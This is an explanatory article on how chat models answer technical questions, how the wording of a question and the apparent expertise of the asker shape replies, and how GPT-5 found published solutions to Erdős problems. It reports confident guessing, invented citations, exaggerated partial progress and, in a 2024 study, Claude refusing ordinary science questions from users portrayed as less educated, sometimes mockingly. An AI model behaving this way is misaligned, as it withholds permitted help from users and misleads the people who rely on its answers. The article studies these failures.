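# Large language models as search tools: detailed answers for expert users, generic or wrong answers for others

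## How a chat model answers a technical question

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a huge collection of web pages, books, papers and code, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit that text well. Further training turns it into a chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which replies to questions written in ordinary language.

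People now ask chat models questions they used to take to a search engine, a paper, the official documentation or a colleague, such as what an error message means, whether someone has already proved a theorem, or which drugs interact. Users commonly have the impression that the quality of the reply depends heavily on who is asking. Well-informed questions seem to get detailed answers, while vague ones seem to get wrong answers or *generic answers*, which leave out the specifics of the question and would fit many others. If this impression is right, chat models most help *expert users*, who know a subject well enough to phrase a question precisely and judge the answer. The way chat models produce replies gives some reason to expect this pattern.

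### One question, answered three ways

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models' factual recall with questions such as which type of error results from using the `delete` operator on `super.prop` in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The operator removes a property from an object, and `super` refers to the object's parent class. JavaScript forbids the combination, and the correct answer is a ReferenceError.

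A model that looks nothing up gives an *answer from memory*. The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply ends. The model never opens a stored copy of a JavaScript manual. If its training text often discussed this error, "ReferenceError" gets a high probability. Otherwise, the model may produce "SyntaxError" or "TypeError". Both are real JavaScript errors that fit the sentence, so the wrong reply reads as smoothly as the right one. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before the visible reply, which developers call thinking or reasoning, but they generate these token by token in the same way.

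For a *search-assisted answer*, the model first writes a search query, perhaps "JavaScript delete super.prop error". A search engine returns results, and the software copies text from some of them into the model's input. The model then predicts a reply as before, but from both the question and the copied text. *Answer engines*, products that return a written summary with citations in place of a list of links, work this way. The model may not search when it should, the query may not find the right pages, a page may be out of date, or the reply may misstate a page that was correct. The model also still needs its memory when it can search because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, it has to understand the context and the acronyms in a question before it can search efficiently.

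A *document-grounded answer* draws on a collection that someone chose beforehand. Here that could be the ECMAScript specification, which officially defines JavaScript and is therefore the *primary source* for any claim about the error. Engineers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation. In a common design, software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. It converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and gives them to the model along with the question. If the rule about `delete` is among them, the model only has to restate it. If the software fetched a passage about `super` in general, the model may supply the rule from what it learned in training, and the user may never notice.

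Links are the best visible sign that a model looked something up, but they are weak evidence because a model can also write citations from memory, including ones for works that do not exist.

### Why the wording matters

The program-generated question about `super.prop` originally referred to the error "in the example of super.prop", which makes sense only to someone with the right manual page open. The revision added the `delete` operator, which rules out most other topics for a reply, so the model's probabilities concentrate on fewer continuations. The addition also makes the question a better search query and brings it closer to the right passage in a document collection.

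Another draft question from the same test asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases did, but a model would probably name *Hadley v Baxendale*, the 1854 English case that textbooks start with. The revised question asks for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, which rules out *Hadley*.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how often language models fall back on the most typical answer. It compared 105 models with people on open questions that call for a single word. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first responses. For trees, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's. A user who asks a second model the same vague question may therefore get the same stock answer. However, these were word-association questions, which are unlike what people usually ask a chat model.

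An invented example shows how a vague question can make a bland reply the best one available. Suppose someone asks why their database is slow, and the question fits four situations: a missing index (probability 0.4), another program locking the table (0.3), too little memory (0.2) and a slow network (0.1). Advice specific to one situation scores +1 if the asker is in that situation. Otherwise it scores −1, because it sends the asker off to fix the wrong thing. Generic advice, along the lines of "check your indexes, your memory and your connection", scores 0.2 everywhere. The best specific answer is the one about the index, and its expected score is

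0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

Generic advice wins.

Suppose the asker writes that the database reads all 40 million rows of a table to find one customer, and this detail raises the probability of a missing index to 0.9. The specific answer then scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, well above the generic one. In general, specific advice scores 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of the most likely situation, so on these numbers it scores higher than generic advice when *p* is above 0.6.

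Training that rewards useful replies and penalises wrong ones pushes a chat model in the same direction as this sum, though no model works through the sum before replying. A model that gives the specific answer to the vague question anyway will be wrong six times in ten. The generic reply and the wrong reply come from the same missing information. The model could also ask the user what the database is doing, a good option that the example leaves out.

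Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, ran 369,837 questions from 13 question-answering datasets through GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They generated six paraphrases of each question, collected an answer to each paraphrase, and automatically scored the answers for *hallucinations*, fluent statements that are false or have no basis in any source. They classed a question as safe if it had no hallucinated answers, borderline if it had one to three, and risky if it had four or more. A language model also labelled each question for 17 features of its wording.

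Lack of specificity had the strongest link with higher risk, multiplying the odds of a worse risk category by about 2.4 with the other features held equal. Questions with a definite answer had odds about a third as high, and a clear intention helped a little. Surprisingly, domain specificity, roughly whether a question belongs to a specialist field, had almost exactly zero effect in the combined data. "Excessive details" went with somewhat higher risk. Detail therefore seems to help when it makes clear which question the user is asking, but technical vocabulary alone or extra context does not.

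Most of this evidence is correlational, but the link between specificity and hallucination risk held when Watson and colleagues compared otherwise similar questions. The scoring may exaggerate the effect. Because the datasets supply reference answers, a sensible reply to the other reading of an ambiguous question can count as a hallucination, which would inflate the effect. The same data also support grounding answers in documents. When the model had to extract its answer from a supplied passage, risk stayed low regardless of question length, but it rose with question length when answers were open-ended.

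Wording may also affect how advanced a reply is, since records of chat conversations suggest that replies follow the level of the question.

### Rare facts

Even a precise question won't get a correct answer if the model cannot produce the fact. This usually happens with rarely documented facts, and the obvious explanation is that the model never stored them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

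One study tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears, then having it complete the sentence or answer a question placed right after the text. The fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either task in most of eight attempts. To count as *knowing* the fact, the model had to pass a harder test, answering four differently worded questions without that text, two in each direction. For example, a model may correctly name the Boardwalk club when asked where Oasis played its first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

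The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking steps. Storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25. With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly. Thinking helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions.

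Models recalled a fact less reliably the more the question differed in form from the training text that contained it. This may give expert users a second advantage, because they tend to phrase questions much as their field's papers and manuals do. That is an inference, since Calderon and colleagues did not compare experts with novices. The storage figure may also not hold for obscure facts, because developers probably give Wikipedia priority in training. A default setting that appears only once, in the manual of a little-used software library, may well be missing from a model altogether.

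### Why models guess

When a model cannot recall a fact, it often makes something up instead of declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate the training text, and some facts in that text follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays or the default setting in the obscure manual. Knowing a million other people's birthdays doesn't help the model predict Kalai's, and for every correct date there are 364 plausible wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues derive that, after the first stage, the error rate on such facts should be at least the share of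 them that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores ends up with one that guesses. If tests took off a point for each error, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more likely right than wrong.

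Developers also train models on people's ratings of replies, which adds to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Novices have little besides confidence and fluency to judge an answer by.

### The training cutoff

A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If the maintainers of a software library rename a function a month after that date, a model answering from memory will give the old name, quite possibly with a good explanation of how to use it. A more precise question won't help, even if it states the new version number, because the new documentation isn't in the training data. The model can give the correct name if it searches the web or the user supplies the documentation, provided the pages describe the right version.

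Tests of recall provide little evidence about the problem. Fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions, published in November 2025, depended on information that first became available that year.

### How reliable the models of 2026 are

The AA-Omniscience benchmark penalises guessing. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering, meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. Models get no search tools and are instructed to answer only if confident. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses a point, and an abstention scores zero. The overall score ranges from −100 to 100.

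At launch in November 2025 only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the most correct answers, at 39%, and had a "hallucination rate" of 81%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 81% of the questions it did not get right. Those wrong answers came to about half of all the questions.

Scores have risen a great deal since. In the autumn 2026 results of *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, and according to Artificial Analysis (2026) models score about two points lower on it on average, so an easier test does not explain the gain.

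The two models reach their totals in different ways. Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, 68%, and its total of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, and its total implies that it got roughly 59% right and only 5% wrong, with the rest unanswered or partly right. An expert who can spot a bad answer might prefer Fable because it gets more questions right, but someone new to the subject is probably better off with Gemini, which is more likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly. Neither error rate applies to everyday questions, which are mostly easier.

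Chat models are still worse at recalling facts than at reasoning. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 very difficult academic questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half.

All these figures come from asking questions once or averaging over attempts, so they don't show whether a user's next answer will be as good as the last. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested this with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries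 and all the variants in a family. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best, at 92.4%.

The exam is hard by design, since Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one model had already failed. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, which matters little for a typed question about JavaScript. Extra reasoning also fixed a far larger share of the errors on text than on images. Still, consistency varied widely across models. The gap between the share of families a model solved at least once and the share it solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

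## A million conversations: how replies follow the level of the question

The questions behind these scores came from test writers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, also publish statistics on what people ask in everyday use. To protect users' privacy, language models sort the conversations into categories and the companies release aggregate figures. Anthropic reports a near-perfect correlation between the level of people's prompts and the level of Claude's replies. This correlation is much weaker evidence that chat models serve expert users best than it first appears.

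### What people use chat models for

Technical questions are a small part of what people ask ChatGPT. In September 2025, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* announced what was then the largest study of consumer use, based on about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports that the study found 24% of use was information-seeking, up from 14% a year earlier. Practical guidance was the biggest category, at about 29%. It includes tutoring, which made up roughly 10% of all messages, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Computer programming made up 4.2%.

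OpenAI has since started a regular data series called OpenAI Signals. In the October 2026 figures, practical advice accounts for 28.1% of requests and coding help for 4.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data* that about one message in five seeks information, and that this share has risen less than the earlier data showed. The two sets of figures therefore can't be read as one trend, and the drop from 24% to about 20% does not mean that people have started looking things up less. Signals also covers only individual plans (OpenAI, 2026, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*), so it misses people who ask their technical questions through an employer's account.

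Claude's users are more technical. Anthropic (2026) sampled one million conversations from its chat website, Claude.ai, between 13 and 20 November 2025 for the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 34% of the conversations, and teaching and coursework tasks made up 15%. People used Claude for work in 46% of conversations, for coursework in 19% and for personal purposes in 35%.

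By February 2026, coursework had dropped to 12% and personal use had grown to 42% (Anthropic, 2026, March edition). Some students were on winter break that week, and new sign-ups were bringing in more casual users. The newest edition, from June, sorts conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common product, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11% (Anthropic, 2026). Explanations, probably the closest match to what people used to get from a search engine, made up 25% of personal conversations but only 9% of work conversations.

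Research sessions with Claude clustered around data analysis, which accounted for 33.7% of sessions in an Anthropic study of 207,049 released in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Scientists might be expected to look things up more than most people do.

All this matters for interpreting the correlation, because the million conversations behind it include bug fixes, essays, recipes and fan fiction as well as technical questions.

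### Years of schooling

For the January edition, Claude separately estimated how many years of formal education a person would need to understand the user's prompts and Claude's replies in each conversation. Twelve years corresponds to a high-school education and sixteen to a college degree. Most of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

Anthropic also found that in countries where users wrote more advanced prompts, Claude's replies were more advanced too. The correlation was 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. (A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Anthropic says this suggests that "how humans prompt the AI determines how effective it can be". It argues that Claude can write at a sophisticated level but tends to do so only for people who write that way themselves. Anthropic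 attributes this to training and instructions, since a developer could instead tell a model to write for a middle-school student every time.

Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and the results give little support to the idea that more advanced prompts make Claude more effective. Tasks that required less than a high-school education, such as answering basic questions about products, succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 66% for college-level tasks, such as developing an analysis plan. The likely reason is that people with more education bring harder problems. Anthropic suggests the same explanation for the lower success rates in countries with more advanced prompts. US states with more advanced prompts had higher success rates, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic controlled for income, type of use and other differences.

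The evidence that advanced users save more time is better. Anthropic estimates that Claude made tasks 9 times faster when the prompt required 12 years of schooling and 12 times faster when it required 16, and the advantage remained after Anthropic adjusted for failed attempts. However, Claude itself estimated how long the tasks took both with and without its help.

The success rates also need careful interpretation, because Claude judges success from the transcript and can easily count a conversation as successful when it contains an invented fact that nobody noticed. For people who use a chat model as a search tool, this kind of error matters most.

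### Do people get better at asking?

The March edition comes closer to comparing similar cases. Anthropic split users into those who had signed up at least six months before and everyone else, and reports that the longer-standing users had a 10% higher success rate. The gap was about 5 percentage points before any adjustments. Longer-standing users may have chosen easier tasks, so Anthropic compared people within the same narrowly defined task, such as financial modelling for a specific company, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. Further adjustments for the model, the country and the type of use brought it to about 4.

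Anthropic favours the explanation that people learn how to get what they want from Claude. But early adopters may have been better at this from the start. Those who signed up a year ago and got poor results have probably left, which makes the experienced group look more successful. Anthropic raises both possibilities, but can't rule them out by comparing different people in a single week. Following the same people for a year would be a much better test.

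This result also doesn't directly answer the question about expert users, because using Claude for six months doesn't give someone expertise in a subject such as chemistry. People who had used Claude longer did write more advanced prompts, by almost one year of schooling for each extra year since signing up, but that could be because programmers and researchers joined early.

### What the correlation leaves out

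Reading level is a poor measure of an answer's quality. "Add an index on the customer column" is easy to read and can be exactly what someone with a slow database needs. A survey of indexing strategies, memory allocation and lock contention takes far more schooling to follow but may still be generic. A wrong reply can also have the same reading level as a right one. For a beginner, a simpler reply may be better because they can understand it.

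Claude also rated both sides of the conversation. If it tends to overestimate the difficulty of text with technical terms, it will overrate both the prompt and the reply, because replies reuse the prompt's words. Anthropic checked its classifiers against a human researcher's judgement on a small set of transcripts, and describes the ratings as right in direction but inexact. The prompt ratings also tend to be higher for occupations where more workers hold degrees. These checks make the individual ratings more believable, but a shared error could still inflate the correlation between prompt and reply ratings.

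The subject of a conversation also affects its reading level. Requests for help with software, and the replies to them, took about 13.8 years of schooling to understand, while those about managing everyday life took a little over 9. If people in two countries asked only about these two subjects, and software made up 60% of conversations in one country and 30% in the other, the first country's prompts and replies would both average about 1.4 more years of schooling than the second's. This would happen even if Claude did not adjust to anybody's way of writing, because some subjects take harder words to discuss.

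The biggest problem is that both published correlations compare averages. Averaging hundreds of conversations removes nearly all the differences between them, and those differences are what an individual user would notice.

Suppose the average level of prompts has a standard deviation of 1 year across countries, and individual conversations have a standard deviation of 3 years around their country's average. Replies vary by the same amounts. The underlying country averages for prompts and replies correlate at 0.95, but within a country, prompts and replies correlate at only 0.3 across conversations. Each country supplies 200 conversations, the minimum for Anthropic's country charts.

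To combine the two levels, multiply each correlation by the two standard deviations, which gives the covariance. Between countries it is 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95, and within a country it is 0.3 × 3 × 3 = 2.7. The variances are 1² = 1 and 3² = 9. For single conversations drawn from the whole world, both levels count in full, so the correlation is

(0.95 + 2.7) / (1 + 9) = 0.365, or about 0.37.

Averaging over 200 conversations divides the within-country parts by 200 and leaves the rest alone. For country averages, the correlation is therefore

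(0.95 + 2.7/200) / (1 + 9/200) = 0.9635 / 1.045, or about 0.92.

In this invented example, the same conversations produce a correlation of 0.92 between countries, almost exactly the 0.925 that Anthropic found, but only 0.3 within countries. A user whose prompt was four years more advanced than a compatriot's could expect a reply only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 years more advanced. The real within-country correlation could be much higher than 0.3, but Anthropic's figure is also compatible with a weak one.

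In the June edition, Anthropic reports a correlation of 0.87 "across conversations", but this may be a correlation between averages for types of output. The figure appears in a sentence about how types of output with more advanced replies also have more advanced prompts. If it compares the averages for the thirty or so types, it has the same weakness as the country figures. If it describes single conversations, it is far above the 0.37 in the example and mostly answers the objection about averages. Replies would then follow prompts closely, though part of the match would still come from the subject. Prompts that led to academic papers needed more than 16 years of schooling on average, and prompts that led to recipes needed fewer than 10.

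Replies in the June data were also about one year more advanced than the prompts, so Claude wasn't just matching its users' level. The gap was widest when people described something to build, at 2.6 years for images and graphics and 1.7 for apps and websites. It was close to zero for blog posts, academic papers and emails. Anthropic thinks this may be because those prompts often contain a draft or source material. Someone who pastes in a thesis paragraph and asks for corrections gets a corrected version back, so the prompt and reply are at nearly the same level.

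### The same question from different people

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by keeping the question fixed and changing only who seems to be asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) did this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They tested three models that are now outdated: GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small open model Llama 3-8B. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They presented each question either after a short biography of the user or on its own.

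Three models answered TruthfulQA questions with and without a biography of the user. One biography described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. Another described Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'" and fixes old cars. A third described Alexei, from a Russian village, who wrote in broken English. All three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users than with no biography. Accuracy fell most for users who had little education and were also not native English speakers.

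Jimmy and the neuroscientist differ in many ways besides education, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language, changing only the education level. This table shows the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly when given those biographies.

| User described | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
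| US, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iran, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| US, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iran, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

The three models behaved differently. Claude lost about 4 points for the less educated American and 26 for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4 hardly changed, although it lost 2 to 3 points on the same questions with another set of biographies of less educated people. Llama did worse with any biography than with none, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, which suggests that the extra text itself lowered its score.

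Claude lost some points by refusing to answer, because refusals counted as not correct. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions for less educated foreign users and 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused to tell a less educated Russian which bombs release much of their energy as heat, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music, but with no biography it correctly answered that nuclear bombs do. Poole-Dayan and colleagues examined refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of them, including imitations of broken English.

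Human raters may be part of the reason models give less accurate answers to people who seem uninformed. Raters who don't know a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and models learn from those rewards. Training may also discourage a model from answering someone it might mislead. In several refusals, Claude said a technical question seemed outside the user's life experience, even though it answered the same question correctly for others.

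This mechanism differs from the one behind vague questions, where the model lacks the information it needs for a specific answer. Here every user asked the same clear question, and Claude still gave some of them worse responses. It is hard to say how often this happened to real people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies are close to caricature, and hardly anyone introduces themselves before asking a factual question. The researchers were concerned about features such as ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about a user and brings them into later conversations. The figures come from 2024 models, and applying them to current models would require running the test again.

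### Whether a model can tell who is asking

Without a biography or a stored memory, a model has to infer the user's expertise from the question, and it often can't. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) gave GPT-4o exam questions from two collections and had it rate the asker on a five-step scale from novice to expert, or answer "unknown". They repeated this five times for each question and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

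With a plain instruction, agreement was 41 on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many disciplines, and 31 on ARC-MCAS, a set of science questions. GPT-4o answered "unknown" 28% of the time on the first set and 83% on the second. More elaborate instructions sometimes raised agreement, but mainly by producing more "unknowns" or by taking a majority vote over several attempts. Cao and Huang treat this as a failing of the model. However, "unknown" seems a good reply when the model has only an exam question that anybody could have pasted in.

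In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that answers questions about a business software platform. In 1,198 earlier queries from inside the company, experts used nearly twice as many of the platform's technical terms as intermediate users and wrote slightly longer sentences. A language model also rated the experts' queries as more expert. These differences suggested that an assistant could recognise experts by how they write.

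Li and colleagues then gave 13 people certification exam questions to answer with the assistant's help, and the pattern reversed. Novices' queries were nearly twice as long as experts' and contained about 60% more jargon. The language model also rated the novices as more expert, at 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.44 for the experts. The novices had copied from the exam questions, often word for word, despite instructions not to. Li and colleagues think they did this because they didn't know how to break the problem down. An assistant that adapted to these queries would have given the novices short answers full of technical terms, when they needed roughly the opposite, longer answers in plain language.

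The study was small, with five novices and four experts, and an exam is unusual because novices can copy its well-phrased questions. Someone with a real fault to fix has to find the words alone, as in an Oxford trial with medical questions, which came closer to that situation. But people often copy wording outside exams too, pasting error messages, lecture notes and sentences from papers into chat models. The finding also fits Watson and colleagues' results on GPT-4o's hallucinations, where specific questions carried less risk but specialist ones did not.

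A model estimates a person's expertise better when it has examples from the same person. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had 40 students use a chatbot for research tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. The students rated their own expertise from 1 to 5 for each of 1,270 queries, and the software recorded how they typed. Given ten of a student's rated queries as examples, GPT-4.1 estimated the rating of another query from its text with an average error of 0.49 points. Adding typing rhythm cut the error to 0.40, because students typed technical terms faster and more evenly when they knew the subject.

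Park and colleagues compare the error of 0.40 with 1.16 for the best earlier method. This comparison overstates the improvement, because just over half of the queries came from self-described novices. Answering "novice" every time would give an average error of about 0.95 on the full set of queries, lower than every earlier method in their comparison. Most of the real improvement came from the text and the ten rated examples, which a chat product doesn't normally have.

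An easier solution is to ask the user. Cao and Huang built a system that asks an average of 1.2 short questions before answering, and they report that this nearly tripled the accuracy of its estimates. In Park and colleagues' study, the chatbot adapted its answers to the students' own ratings, and satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5. This is a decent argument for telling a chat model how much one knows about a subject, though higher satisfaction doesn't mean the answers were more accurate. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results are a reason to leave out other personal details.

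There is less evidence that adapted answers help people get things right. In Li and colleagues' exam, the adapted assistant also used what participants had reported about themselves. On questions where they consulted the assistant, novices scored 56% with adapted answers and 49% without, and experts scored 74% and 68%. Intermediate users scored lower with adapted answers, at 51% compared with 56%. With four or five people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. Novices liked the adapted answers when they had time to read them, but the longer explanations seem to have slowed them down during the exam.

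Even with the ordinary assistant, experts scored 19 points higher than novices on the questions they took to it, though not necessarily because they got better replies. The experts mostly used the assistant to check answers they already had in mind, and they were more likely to notice when it made something up and ignore it.

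## Mathematicians looking for forgotten proofs

Mathematicians can ask a chat model unusually precise questions and check an answer by reading the proof. They have long had trouble finding existing results, because nobody can keep track of every published theorem. The best-documented attempts to find them with chat models involve problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved across his more than 1,500 published papers.

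Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects these problems. At the end of October 2025, it had 1,105 problems, 685 of them listed as open. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Bloom as saying that the label "only means I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it".

Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University worked on problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem. Only later did he find that a 1976 paper, "On a problem of P. Erdős", had solved it. In October 2025 he came across problem 339, which looked too easy to have stayed open. In the past he would have searched Google until he found a reference, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* This time he gave a screenshot of the problem to GPT-5 Pro, a version of OpenAI's model that reasons for longer, and it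 found a paper with the solution on the first try.

### Ten solutions and a deleted post

Sawhney then teamed up with Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, to have GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem listed as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each prompt included a link to the problem or a screenshot of it, with instructions to ignore the "open" label and look online for a full or partial answer. GPT-5 also filtered the replies.

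The search found published solutions to 10 problems, about 1.5% of those listed as open, and notable partial progress on 10 more. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely presented a reference as a solution, though it sometimes exaggerated partial progress. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), however, describes a project in which an AI tool suggested some references that did not exist and others that did not support the claims attached to them. Such references have also appeared in print.

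Writing the prompts required no expertise. Erdős had stated the problems, Bloom had worked out the most sensible reading where the wording was ambiguous, and anyone could have pasted in the page. Sawhney and Sellke needed their training afterwards, to decide whether a paper proved the statement.

Sellke announced the results on X, describing the problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that he didn't know about. Weil deleted his post. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts the exchange. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrongly wrote that GPT-5 had regurgitated answers from the internet as its own. GPT-5 had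 named the papers they came from.

### What a keyword search would have missed

Problem 339 is about sets of whole numbers whose members can be added to make every large enough number. The squares are one example, since every positive whole number is a sum of at most four of them. If every large number is a sum of at most *r* members of a set, do the sums of exactly *r* different members always make up more than a vanishing share of the whole numbers? The question comes from a 100-page paper full of other problems, and about 700 later works cite that paper. Someone searching by citation or keyword would have to sort through hundreds of those works. A chat model lets the user search for the statement itself without guessing which words the solver used.

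The solution to problem 515 uses different terms from the problem. Erdős asked whether, for a certain kind of function *f*, there is always a path to infinity along which the integral of 1/|*f*|^λ is finite for every λ > 0. A 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his problem has a theorem about integrals of 1/e^*F*, where *F* is any function of a broad type called subharmonic. Choosing *F* = λ log|*f*| makes e^*F* equal to |*f*|^λ, so the theorem answers Erdős's question.

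Sawhney and Sellke still had to check a definition. The function log|*f*| drops to minus infinity wherever *f* is zero, so the theorem covers the problem only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows such points. It does, and GPT-5 helped by pointing to the passages that make this clear. It later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27. (Bubeck and colleagues give the definition of "subharmonic" backwards in their write-up, which is another reason to open the original paper.)

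For problem 750, GPT-5 supplied a step that was missing from the paper it found. A mathematician can check the step in a minute, but a search engine would not have provided it. A weaker version of the problem requires a network that needs infinitely many colours if linked points must have different colours. Any *m* of its points must also include at least (½ − ε)*m* with no links among them, where ε is a small fixed number. The paper, published in 1982, proves that a network can need infinitely many colours and still have, among any *m* points, at least (1 − ε)*m* that split into two sides with no links inside either. GPT-5 pointed out that the larger side is enough. If *m* is 1,000 and ε is 0.1, the two sides have at least 900 points between them, so the larger has at least 450, and the problem requires only 400.

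Problem 1043 concerns the region where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. The question is whether this region always casts a shadow of length 2 or less on some straight line. Pommerenke showed in a 1961 paper that it does not, by describing a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 in every direction. The result appears in a brief remark between two theorems, and even the paper's reviewer for the database MathSciNet overlooked it. The remark relies on an earlier paper in German, which contains most of the proof. GPT-5 translated and explained the German proof, and Sawhney and Sellke verified it themselves. A beginner could have got the same translation but would have had to trust the mathematics without checking it.

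Sometimes it also takes an expert to see that a strange reference is worth following up. Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at Berkeley, gave GPT-5 an unpublished theorem about covering convex sets and asked for similar known results. The reply highlighted a paper from 2000 on optimising several goals at once, which looked so unrelated that it could have been mistaken for a hallucination. Zhivotovskiy worked through the paper's proof and found that it dealt with the same kind of covering. He and his colleagues then used the connection to extend their theorem.

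Bubeck and colleagues, many of whom work for OpenAI, chose these examples to illustrate what GPT-5 can do. Sawhney later joined the company. But the papers GPT-5 found are public, so other mathematicians can check whether they solve the problems.

### A proof without its source

Bubeck and colleagues also include a cautionary tale from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, about a problem involving patterns of links between *n* points. A parity check rejects a pattern if it has an odd number of links from some chosen set. The problem is to find the smallest number of checks that is enough to reject every clique, meaning a pattern in which two or more points are all linked to each other and there are no other links.

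With three points, it is enough to check whether the total number of links is even, because a clique of two points has one link and a clique of three has three, both odd numbers. With four points, the largest clique has six links, so it passes this check. Four points turn out to need two checks.

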